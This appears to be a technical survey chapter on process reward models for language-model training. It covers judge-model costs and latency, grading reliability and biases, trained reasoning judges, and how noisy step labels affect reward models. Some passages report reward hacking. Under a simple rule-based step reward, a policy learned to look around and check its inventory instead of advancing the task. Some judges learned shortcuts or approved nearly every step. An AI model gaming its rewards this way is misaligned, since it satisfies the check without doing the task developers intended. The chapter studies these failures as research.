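The judge's delay can matter as much as its price. Fan and colleagues measured median response times of 7.3 to 10.3 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5. If every call took that long, the 512 calls in one update would take 62 to 88 minutes in sequence, or 58 to 82 seconds with 64 calls running at once. Over 500 updates, even the parallel calls would add 8 to 11 hours unless the developer overlapped judging with other work.

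Measured overheads vary widely. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose chess moves and explain them. Training took about 25 percent longer when GPT-4o-mini graded each explanation. Their method, Verifiable Process Supervision, checks the explanation's claims against a chess engine's output. These checks lengthened a training update by about 3 percent, from roughly 610 seconds to 630. If the 25 percent applies to the same 610-second update, the judge added about 150 seconds, compared with 20 for the engine checks.

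The 20 seconds don't include running the engine. Kim and colleagues had used it to analyse the training positions in advance, which was possible because the positions don't change with the policy. They therefore did this computation once instead of repeating it throughout training, as developers do when they train a PRM.

Methods that don't use a judge can still need extra computation throughout training. In *P2S*, the policy produces its own reference solutions during training, and step rewards come from the probabilities it assigns to parts of them. Zhong and colleagues estimate that each problem takes K + m² passes through the policy, where K is here the number of candidate reference solutions and m is the number of steps in the response. The m² term is there because the method compares each point in the response with each possible continuation of the reference. A 10-step response takes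 about 100 passes, which have to be repeated every time the policy trains on the problem.

### Renewing the scorer

A PRM learns from responses by particular models, but the policy's responses change as it trains. Rollout labels are also "highly sensitive to the sampling policy", according to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), so a label that was accurate for an early version of the policy can be wrong for a later one. The survey by Zheng and colleagues presents PRM development as a loop in which developers generate data, train a PRM, use it to improve the policy, and collect better data from the improved policy. Developers have to pay for new labels in each round.

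If a developer retrains the PRM after every 100 updates of the run above, using all the responses since the last retraining, each round needs labels for 51,200 responses. Self-hosted rollouts would take about 1.1 billion tokens and cost $55 to $280. Labeling with Claude Sonnet 5 would cost $550 to $1,400. Having a specialist read each response once would cost about $177,000 and take 11,800 hours. Even with 100 specialists, policy training would have to pause for about three working weeks each round or continue with the old PRM.

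The developer can reduce these costs by relabelling only a sample, or by using a method such as ActPRM to choose which responses to relabel. Duan and colleagues suggest repeating this kind of selection as future work. A prompted judge needs no new training labels, but the developer still needs some trusted labels to check whether it remains accurate on the policy's newer responses.

### Asking an existing model about each step

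Step rewards can offset some of their cost if they help the policy learn in fewer updates, as Cheng and colleagues found with their PRM. Fan and colleagues report such a saving with DM-PRM, which also avoids the cost of labelling steps. DM-PRM uses Jev 1.13, an existing commercial "decision model" that answers yes/no questions with probabilities and writes no text. Fan and colleagues ask it only whether each step made progress towards completing the task, and they neither fine-tune it nor give it labelled steps.

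They tested DM-PRM on agents, meaning policies that act in an environment. A step is therefore an action together with the environment's reply. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent has up to 50 steps to do something like heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, it has up to 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches an instruction. Each step receives the advantage

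A = A_outcome + w × (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where A_outcome is the usual advantage from the final result, p is the model's probability that the step made progress, and w is a weight. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities across all attempts at the same task.

For example, in the first round of ALFWorld training, the average probability was 0.15 for all steps, 0.37 for picking something up and 0.06 for actions with no effect. If one task had these averages and σ were 0.2, an average pick-up would gain 1.1w and an average action with no effect would lose 0.45w. The policy can therefore learn from a task even when all eight attempts fail, as happened in the first round on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks.

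Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with several algorithms, with and without DM-PRM. GRPO by itself uses only the final result, while GraphGPO already assigns credit to steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same situations.

| Training method | ALFWorld success, familiar rooms | ALFWorld success, new rooms | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
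| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

DM-PRM's gains over GRPO are large. Its gains over GraphGPO are about five points on ALFWorld and two on WebShop, and the WebShop gain is smaller than the variation between runs. Most of WebShop's standard test goals also appear in training, so the GRPO comparison was repeated with test goals separate from the training goals. DM-PRM again did better, with 77.0 percent success against 69.2, though each method was run only once.

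Scoring on ALFWorld took about ten seconds per round, less than 2 percent of the training time. It cost $0.039 per 1,000 steps, or about $19 for a run of 150 rounds. Because the agents learned to finish sooner, the runs with DM-PRM used over a third fewer environment steps than those with GRPO alone and took 8 to 14 percent less time, including the scoring. At the same price per step, the 2.6 million verdicts in the mathematics example would cost about $100. This is only a price comparison, since Fan and colleagues didn't train a policy on mathematics.

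Each round still requires a fee and a short wait, both of which grow with the number and length of the attempts. Each new environment also needs its own question and some testing. On WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases got low scores and searches got high ones. In a pilot run, this led the agent to buy less, with purchases falling from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts within three rounds. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. They also reduced the weight from 1 to 0.3 and chose the final question from four versions. The main runs took about 1,120 GPU-hours, and the pilots, ablations and variants brought the total to about 1,970.

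A simple rule would avoid the fee, but the one tested did worse than no step reward. It gave 0 to invalid, repeated or ineffective actions and 1 to everything else. The policy learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in 11.4 percent of familiar-room tasks, compared with 37.1 percent for GRPO with no step reward and 72.1 percent with DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single run.

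DM-PRM also makes training depend on an outside company. Jev 1.13 is a closed model, and training stops if a run can't reach it after repeated attempts.

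## How reliable a judge model is at grading steps

The savings from replacing annotators with a judge model depend on how often the judge is wrong. A judge can accept a wrong step or reject a correct one. Even a low rate of either mistake can add up over a solution, because the judge can go wrong on any of its many steps.

### How mistakes add up

Let f be the probability that the judge rejects a correct step. If its mistakes on different steps are independent, it passes a correct solution of n steps with probability

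(1 − f)^n.

A judge that accepts 95 percent of correct steps passes only 36 percent of correct 20-step solutions, while one that accepts 99 percent of correct steps passes 82 percent.

Let m be the probability that the judge accepts a wrong step. To find a first error at step k, it has to accept the k − 1 steps before it and then reject step k, which happens with probability

(1 − f)^(k − 1) × (1 − m).

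Suppose a judge flags each correct step as wrong with probability f = 0.05 and misses an error with probability m = 0.3, independently at each step. The probability that its first flag falls on the solution's first error is 0.63 if that error is at step 3 and 0.44 if it is at step 10, because a later error leaves more correct steps that the judge could flag first.

Suppose a developer uses this judge to filter 20-step solutions, half of them correct and half containing one wrong step. The judge passes 0.95^20, or 36 percent, of the correct solutions and 0.3 × 0.95^19, or 11 percent, of the flawed ones, so 24 percent of the solutions that pass are flawed. Telling the judge to be stricter makes it miss fewer wrong steps but usually makes it reject more correct ones.

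### Accuracy on ProcessBench

As a baseline for their own PRM, Gadetsky and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as a judge that writes no reasoning. They took the probabilities the model gives to "+" and "−" after each step and chose the first-error position that makes the whole sequence of marks most probable. On GSM8K, the grade-school part of ProcessBench, this judge found the first error in 37 percent of flawed solutions and passed 75 percent of correct ones. On Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level part, it found the first error in 19 percent of flawed solutions and passed 44 percent of correct ones.

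That is a weak judge by 2026 standards. The table compares its F1 with a 2024 score for GPT-4o, listed in *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and three scores from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026).

| Judge | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, no reasoning | 49.8 | 26.6 | 37 |
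| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The average score rose from 62 out of 100 for GPT-4o to 79 for GPT-5.4-Instruct. Both 2026 models still score lower than o1-mini, which was released in 2024. o1-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and that may matter more here than its age. Every judge in the table does worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones.

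### Accuracy on harder mathematics

ProcessBench contains solutions by open models from 2024, mostly to problems with a short final answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which are open-ended, such as proofs. Annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, labelled 1,860 steps and found 42 percent wrong. They graded strictly, also marking a step wrong if it built on an earlier mistake or relied on a result that the solution hadn't justified.

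At finding the first error, GPT-5 scored 69.7, o3 57.3, the 72-billion-parameter PRM by Zhang and colleagues 37.3, and GPT-4.1 21.3. The same PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench.

The test also asks for a verdict on every step. Pandit and colleagues summarise the results by two averages of the same two accuracies, one on correct steps and one on wrong steps. If A is the plain average and H the harmonic mean, the two accuracies are

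A ± √(A² − A × H).

GPT-4.1's accuracies on correct and wrong steps have an arithmetic mean (A) of 56.2 and a harmonic mean (H) of 24.7, so the two accuracies are 98 and 14 percent. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker judges mark nearly every step as correct, so GPT-4.1 must have accepted 98 percent of the correct steps and caught 14 percent of the wrong ones. That makes it nearly useless for finding mistakes. For GPT-5 the two accuracies are 94 and 79 percent, but the averages don't show which is which.

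These results also allow a rough check on the assumption that mistakes are independent. The solutions average 9.3 steps. Even if GPT-5 accepted 94 percent of correct steps, it would pass only about 59 percent of correct nine-step solutions if its mistakes were independent. Its accuracies on whole solutions work out at 94 and 86 percent, so it passed at least 86 percent of the correct ones. Its false alarms therefore seem to fall mostly on a few solutions, though fully correct solutions may also be shorter or easier to check. When a judge's false alarms cluster in this way, the formula (1 − f)^n underestimates the share of correct solutions that pass.

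By August 2026, newer models had barely changed the best score. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on every-step grading with the Hard2Verify prompt, compared with the 85.8 reported for GPT-5. With the paper's own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus 4.6 accepted about 90 percent of the correct steps but caught only 62.5 percent of the wrong ones.

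Part of that gap may come from the prompt. The judge has to list defects, so if it lists only the original mistake, it gets no credit for the later steps that are wrong because of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5 with this prompt, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1 with the Hard2Verify prompt. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at mathematics.

Judges have more trouble grading the steps of agents. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether judges can find an error that researchers have inserted into a record of agents' steps. GPT-4.1 named the right step in 58.8 percent of 311 records, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 percent. Most of their wrong answers pointed to a later step, typically eight steps after the error. If a developer used these late verdicts as rewards, training would penalise a step where the trouble became visible instead of the step that caused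 it. Inserted errors may differ from those that models make naturally. Pandit and colleagues raise this objection against PRMBench, a test of step scorers that also relies on inserted errors.

### Biases in judges' verdicts

A judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes are random or favour particular kinds of text. In the best-known experiments on this, judges compare whole answers rather than individual steps. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured three biases in the judges of the time.

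In one test of order bias, judges chose the better of two similar answers, then chose again with the answers swapped. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 46 percent. Order can also affect a judge that grades one solution at a time, because it reads the steps in sequence. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, noticed that a judge that has called one step incorrect becomes more likely to call the next ones incorrect too. They call this step label interference and give examples but no rate. Judging each step in a separate call would prevent it, but the judge would have to reread the solution each time. Stopping at the first rejected step also prevents it, but then wrongly rejecting one step ends the grading.

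In a 2023 test of length bias, researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4. This suggests that stronger judges can largely overcome the bias. The experiment did not test the grading of individual steps, where padding might have a different effect because a judge checking one line of algebra has less text to influence its decision.

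There was weaker evidence that judges prefer their own style. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate about 25 percent higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers. The team considered the data too limited for a firm conclusion. These results also concerned whole answers, not individual steps. The same bias in step grading would matter most when one model both writes and judges the solutions, as SPARE allows.

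Step grading is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When Khalifa and colleagues changed a few words in a judge's instructions, its ProcessBench F1 moved by as much as 3 to 4 points. Many published methods differ by less than that, so comparing two judges with different prompts can be misleading.

The second is chance, because a judge usually samples its verdict and repeated runs on the same solution can disagree. The improvement from combining several runs indirectly measures this disagreement. Zhao and colleagues averaged eight runs of their 7-billion-parameter judge and raised its F1 from 75.2 to 80.5. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a majority vote over eight runs and gained only 2.2 points, from 61.9 to 64.1.

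Voting over repeated runs helps only a little, which implies that the judge makes mostly the same mistakes each time, and more runs don't correct those. If every run had an independent 80 percent chance of being right about a step, a majority of seven runs would be right 97 percent of the time. Xiong and colleagues suggest that voting helps little because each verdict has only two possible values, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the 97 percent figure already assumes two possible verdicts.

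Wang, Singh and colleagues had more success with three runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b. Each run lists defects independently, then either another call checks and merges the lists or the runs debate until they agree. On Hard2Verify, the combined verdict scored up to 12 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although each of those models did better than a single run of gpt-oss-120b. The combined method cost 8 to 16 percent as much as Opus 4.6. Part of the gain comes from the extra checking, so it isn't a clean measure of disagreement between runs.

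Mistakes that the judge shares with the policy are harder to deal with. If both have learned the same false theorem, the policy uses it and the judge marks the step correct, on every run. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that on one leaderboard dataset, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study compared final answers rather than verdicts on steps, but the same concern applies because a judge has to use its own knowledge to check a step. Using a judge from another company therefore helps less than it might seem to.

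Shared errors also undermine evaluation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that evaluation becomes circular when judges from the same model family supply the training reward and then grade the result. It recommends evaluating with a different judge, human labels kept out of training, or something a program can check.

### Judging many rules at once

Prompts for step grading often combine several criteria. VersaPRM's judge, for example, weighs four in a single verdict. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026) that a judge applies a rule more leniently when the rule appears in a longer list.

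Six judge models checked 500 exchanges between users and AI models against a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Each judge checked every exchange both with the whole list in one call and with one rule per call. A response that breaks any rule breaks the list, so the two methods should agree. In one exchange, a model told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

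Verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the judge, and almost always became more lenient. The verdict on a list of rules conflicted with the single-rule verdicts in roughly 10 to 30 percent of exchanges when the list had two rules, and in 40 to 80 percent when it had all 57. When the judges had to state a verdict on each rule before the overall one, the two almost always matched, so the conflicts must have come from judges reading the rules differently in a list, rather than from errors in combining their own verdicts.

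Accumulated false alarms could account for part of the growth with the length of the list. The single-rule method makes 57 separate checks, and one false alarm is enough to make the list count as broken. If each check independently had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, 44 percent of faultless responses would fail at least one. The same arithmetic applies to a long solution. It can't account for the leniency that Liao and colleagues measured on individual rules.

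The stricter verdict is not always the right one. In another example on the project's website, Liao and colleagues show a user who is "a bit buzzed" asking about taking the wheel from a much drunker driver, and the model's response urges an immediate switch. The judge GPT-OSS-120B rated this response as encouraging illegal behaviour when given only the rule against that, but rated it safe when given the full list. One rule can affect how another applies, and the rule list has no reference answers to check verdicts against.

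Having the judge go through the rules one at a time in its reply reduced the inconsistency for three of the six models and increased it for two. Training a judge to agree with its single-rule verdicts worked better, as did rewriting the rules to make their interactions explicit. These results come from grading whole responses, mostly with much longer lists of rules than a step-grading prompt contains. The two-rule result is the closest to step grading, and it is enough to justify asking the judge about correctness separately from usefulness or clarity.

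### Reasoning before scoring

The usual proposed remedy for unreliable judges is to have them work through a step before scoring it, and good evidence supports this. Fan, Cong and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.8 on ProcessBench when prompted to reason before giving labels, compared with 47.5 when prompted for labels only.

Longer reasoning doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the version of the same model trained to think at length, scored 60.3. Khalifa and colleagues found that reasoning models often made poor judges before further training. Some solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. One judge's accurate verdicts usually took under 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones were especially common at 7,000 to 8,000. The length may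 not be the main cause of the errors, because harder solutions may both take longer to judge and lead to more mistakes.

Several teams have therefore trained judges specifically to reason about steps.

**ThinkPRM**, by Khalifa and colleagues, started from the human-labelled solutions in PRM800K. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote a critique of each solution with a verdict on every step. The team kept a critique only if it had the right format, wasn't too long and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which used about 8,000 human labels, and fine-tuned several reasoning models on them. Fine-tuning the largest model took four and a half hours on one GPU.

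The resulting 14-billion-parameter judge beat a conventional PRM built on the same model and trained on all 712,000 labels by up to 8 F1 points. The human labels mattered even though there were few of them. When the team selected critiques only for correctly judging whether the final answer was right, they had almost twice as many training examples (128,000 instead of 65,000), but the judge trained on them was substantially worse at guiding a search.

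Some of ThinkPRM's improvement over untrained judges comes from learning to finish in the required format. Its scores are also hard to compare with others. Khalifa and colleagues report that training raised the F1 of their 1.5-billion-parameter judge by more than 70 points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Fan, Cong and colleagues report only 53.9 and 52.9 for the larger 14-billion-parameter version on the same parts, so the two teams probably scored the verdicts differently. ThinkPRM-14B averages 59.1 in Fan, Cong and colleagues' table, below the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which suggests that a newer base model can help more than special training on an older one.

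GenPRM, by Zhao and colleagues, uses no human step labels. It first runs 32 to 128 rollouts per step, with more for problems the completer rarely solves. A step counts as correct if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. QwQ-32B then analyses each step in words and writes a short program to check it. The team runs the program and returns its output to the model, which continues its analysis and identifies the first wrong step. If this judgment conflicts with any of the rollout labels, the team discards the whole solution. This removes about 51 percent of the data, leaving 23,000 training examples. The method still needs known final answers for the rollouts and a capable judge to write the critiques. If the rollout labels and the judge contain the same mistake, it stays in the data.

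GenPRM offers a well-controlled test of whether reasoning improves a judge's grading. Zhao and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model on the same examples to answer "Yes" or "No" without writing a critique. It scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, while GenPRM scored 75.2. GenPRM's written analysis contributed more than the programs it writes and runs. With eight votes, a judge trained only to write analysis scored 78.8, one trained only to write and run programs scored 69.6, and one trained to do both scored 80.5.

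StepWiser, by Xiong and colleagues, trains the judge with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning it on fixed critiques. They first teach the policy to divide its solutions into coherent chunks, because splitting at blank lines often separates a sentence from the equation it introduces. They then sample 16 rollouts from the end of each chunk and use the results to label the chunk good or bad. The labels that worked best account for both the rollouts' success rate and how much the chunk changed it. The judge writes an analysis and a verdict, and its reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

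This also requires known answers, and it takes a lot of computing. Labelling for the 7-billion-parameter version took about 14 days on eight GPUs, and training the judge took five more days. The judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a conventional PRM trained on the same labels.

Not all of that gain comes from reasoning. Xiong and colleagues separated the two changes using a slightly different set of labels.

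| Training method | 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PRM | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, analysis then verdict | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning and reasoning each add about 12 points for the larger model, but reasoning adds only 2 for the smaller one, presumably because its analysis is too often wrong to help. Fine-tuning the small model on selected critiques, which is roughly what ThinkPRM and GenPRM do, left it no better than the conventional PRM. This simpler method may have been enough for ThinkPRM and GenPRM because they started from models that had already learned to reason at length.

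The balance of labels mattered as much as reasoning did. Most chunks are correct, so a judge can earn a high reward by approving nearly everything. When the team didn't balance the numbers of correct and incorrect chunks, the 7-billion-parameter judge approved too many chunks and its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9, even though only 56.5 percent of the data in that run was positive.

Other methods reduce the need for labels further. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses more computation for verification to generate training critiques without human labels or known answers. In TIPS, by Fan, Cong and colleagues, the judge gives a verdict on every step and on the final answer, but is rewarded only for its verdict on the final answer. Trained with right-or-wrong labels on 3,200 solutions and no step labels, a 4-billion-parameter thinking model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, outscoring GPT-5.4-Instruct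 and Claude Opus 4.7.

TIPS works only if the judge reaches its verdict on the answer by checking the steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained this way, kept getting better at judging final answers, but its step grading peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned some other way to detect wrong solutions. The benefit was also smaller for agents, whose failures often come from something they didn't do rather than from a visibly wrong step. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which scores judges on finding the first bad step in records of agents using tools, the same thinking model improved only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent.

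Khalifa and colleagues found that, even with reasoning, their trained judges still suffer from step label interference and give scores that cluster near 0 and 1. Once a judge has written an argument for "correct", it gives that word a probability close to 1 whether or not the argument is sound. A person can read the analysis to see where the judge went wrong, but the score gives little sign that it did.

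## What a reward model learns from imperfect labels

When a judge model accepts a wrong step, or a rollout recovers from one, a wrong label enters the training data. The effect on the PRM depends on whether the wrong labels follow a pattern. If one label in five were flipped at random, a PRM trained on enough data would score clearly correct steps at about 0.8 and clearly wrong ones at about 0.2, because training pushes each score towards the average label. A threshold of 0.5 would still separate them. But if the wrong labels fall mostly on correct steps in hard problems, the PRM can learn to give hard problems low scores, and more data of the same kind will reinforce this.

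### The same responses with different labels

To compare labelling methods, Zhang and colleagues, who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, labelled the same 860,000 responses twice, once with rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels, and a third PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. The two middle columns below are for the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench.

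| Source of labels | Training samples | First errors found | Correct solutions passed | F1, all four parts | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the labels. PRM800K also contains different problems and solutions, so its labels may not explain all of its lead. But the PRM trained on it also did best on the harder olympiad problems, even though PRM800K's problems all come from the MATH dataset.

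The PRMs trained with the two automatic labeling methods had opposite faults. The one trained on rollout labels rejected nearly half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, as one would expect if the completers often failed to solve hard problems even from correct steps. On grade-school problems, where completers rarely fail, the same PRM scored 74.0, against 60.9 for the judge-trained PRM.

The judge-trained PRM passed almost all solutions, including most of the flawed ones. It was more lenient than the judge, which found 36.6 percent of the first errors on Omni-MATH and had an average F1 of 61.2 when it graded ProcessBench directly. The PRM scored about 15 points lower than the judge. One likely reason is that the judge writes an analysis before its verdict, while the PRM scores each step in a single pass.

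Increasing the training data from 860,000 to 3 million samples with hard rollout labels barely changed the PRM's score, which was 40.2 with the larger set. Better estimates of the success rate wouldn't fix the underlying problem either, because the success rate doesn't measure whether a step is correct. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that the share of successful rollouts is an unbiased estimate of the completer's true success rate V, with variance V(1 − V)/N for N rollouts. They reduce the variance by also using rollouts from the next step, which helps about as much as raising N from 8 to 10.

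*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), another test of step scorers, reports that a PRM from the Math-Shepherd project tends to flag correct steps near the start of a solution as wrong. Rollout labels could cause this, because a completer that starts from an early step has more steps left to get wrong.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data quantity for problems that include images. The full dataset has 565,096 responses, with 16 rollouts per step. Training on a random quarter of it reduced accuracy only moderately, and training on a well-chosen tenth matched the full set. To choose that tenth, they favoured responses that contain both right and wrong steps and in which the steps labelled correct have high success rates.

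Li and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing a quarter of the data. One selected the responses with the lowest average success rates, and the other prioritized responses that had both steps labeled correct and steps labeled wrong. The two subsets had similar shares of wrong steps, 12.6 and 11.0 percent, but the second gave better results. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that were labeled correct because one or two of 16 rollouts succeeded by luck. In their analysis, such steps act like wrong steps with flipped labels.

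Zhang and colleagues found that F1 fell from 40.2 to 29.5 as they raised the success rate required to label a step correct from above 0 to above 7/8. This is compatible with the previous finding because steps with few successes include both wrong steps that a rollout repaired and correct steps from which the solution is hard to finish. Relabelling them all as wrong corrects the first group but mislabels the second, while leaving out the responses that contain them avoids both errors.

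### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues also trained a PRM on only the roughly 40 percent of responses for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on the first error, or that there was none. It scored 46.3, six points higher than with all the rollout labels but no higher than with all the judge's labels. The only benefit of agreement filtering over using all the judge's labels on this dataset was that training took less compute.

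The result was much stronger on the larger dataset, where filtering cut 3 million samples to 1.5 million and raised F1 from 40.2 to 66.5. However, the team didn't train a PRM on the judge's labels for all 3 million, so it isn't clear how much of the 26-point gain came from requiring agreement rather than from the judge's labels alone. Size probably matters too, since the filtered set is over four times as large as the earlier one and extra data may help more once the labels are cleaner.

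The team's released PRMs, also trained on filtered data, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, while the judge that helped filter their data scored 61.2. The rollouts may explain some of this gap, since they draw on known final answers that the judge never saw. The PRMs also started from models specialised in mathematics.

Agreement helps because two sources with different weaknesses seldom make the same mistake. If their accuracies on right-or-wrong labels are a and b, and their mistakes are independent, the labels on which they agree have accuracy

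ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly, using a weak and a strong completer instead of rollouts and a judge. On a sample of 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's hard labels were 78.2 percent accurate and the strong one's were 83.4 percent accurate. Where the two agreed, the labels were 94.1 percent accurate. The formula predicts 94.7 percent, so the completers' mistakes were close to independent.

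The two completers tend to err in opposite directions. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133, and a solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. The strong completer switches to 19 × 7 when this doesn't give whole numbers and reaches the right answer, 205, so its hard label for the flawed step is 1. The weak completer continues with 13 and 10 and gets 529/4, so its label is 0. The filter drops the step because the labels disagree. It also drops a correct but difficult step if the weak completer fails where the strong one succeeds.

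With this filter, Wang and colleagues used only about 5,000 samples to train a PRM for problems with images. Making the data took 1/45 of the GPU time needed for 300,000 samples with ordinary rollout labels. But the 94.1 percent figure comes from completers made by different companies, Mistral and Alibaba. For the training data, the team used a small and a large model from the same Qwen series, whose mistakes may overlap more.

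Keeping only the labels that two sources agree on quickly becomes less effective as the sources share more mistakes. If two independent sources are each 80 percent accurate, the labels they agree on are 94 percent accurate. If half of each source's mistakes are on steps that both get wrong for the same reason, and the rest are independent, the figure drops to 86 percent. If all their mistakes coincide, the filter removes nothing. In the Qwen study, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen models for the responses, the rollouts and the judge, so an error common to the whole family could pass every check.

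The filter also removes some labeling errors more reliably than others. Two sources that both misplace an error in a ten-step solution will rarely mark the same wrong step, but they can easily both label a flawed solution as correct. For example, the invalid cancellation in the chess problem gets a rollout label of 1, so if the judge also misses the mistake, the filter keeps the wrong label.

Filtering also gives hard labels an advantage over soft ones. Both gave an F1 of 40.2 before filtering, but afterwards hard labels scored 66.5 and soft labels 49.3. The filter compares the judge's verdicts with hard labels, so the hard labels that survive mostly record whether steps are correct, while the soft labels on the same responses still record how often the completer succeeds. For example, a correct step from which three out of eight rollouts succeed keeps a soft label of 0.375, even though the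 judge marked it correct.

Discarding every doubtful label can also hurt a reward model. *DC-W2S* (2026), a study of biological reasoning, found that training on the most reliable 62 percent of step labels gave nearly the same F1 score, about 64, as training on all of them. Adding steps that looked doubtful on their own but reliable alongside neighbouring ones improved results on unfamiliar kinds of data.

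### What best-of-N selection hides

Best-of-N selection ranked these PRMs in the opposite order. The rollout-trained PRM picked correct answers most often and the human-trained one least often, though all three were within one percentage point of each other. All three did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was correct 66.2 percent of the time.

The contrast is even larger between the released 72-billion-parameter PRM and an outcome scorer of the same size. Zhang and colleagues report best-of-8 accuracies of 69.3 percent for the PRM and 68.9 percent for the outcome scorer. With 64 responses per problem, on a somewhat different set of tests, the outcome scorer led 60.5 to 59.2. But on ProcessBench, the PRM scored 78.3, while the outcome scorer, which the team applied to each step in turn, scored 38.9.

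This is partly because there is little room to improve. At least one of the eight responses was right for 74.7 percent of problems, so even a perfect selector could beat choosing the most common answer by only 8.5 points. On GSM8K, it could gain only 1.4 points.

Best-of-N also counts only final answers, and many right answers come from flawed reasoning. People checked right-answer responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the policy in these tests, and found a wrong step in 5.1 percent of them on GSM8K, 11.9 on MATH, 27.4 on OlympiadBench and 43.4 on Omni-MATH. Best-of-N gives a PRM no credit for correctly scoring such a response low. If the PRM then picks a wrong-answer response whose mistake it missed, it loses a point that a PRM that had missed the flawed step in the right-answer response would have won.

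Zhang and colleagues tested the PRMs on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The rollout-trained PRM found the error in 22.2 percent of them, the judge-trained one in 26.2 percent and the human-trained one in 38.2 percent, the reverse of their best-of-8 ranking. The two released PRMs found it in 53.9 and 58.1 percent, so they still missed over 40 percent of the cases in which step scores should be most useful. All these figures are averages over four parts of the benchmark, one of which has only seven such solutions, so small differences mean little.

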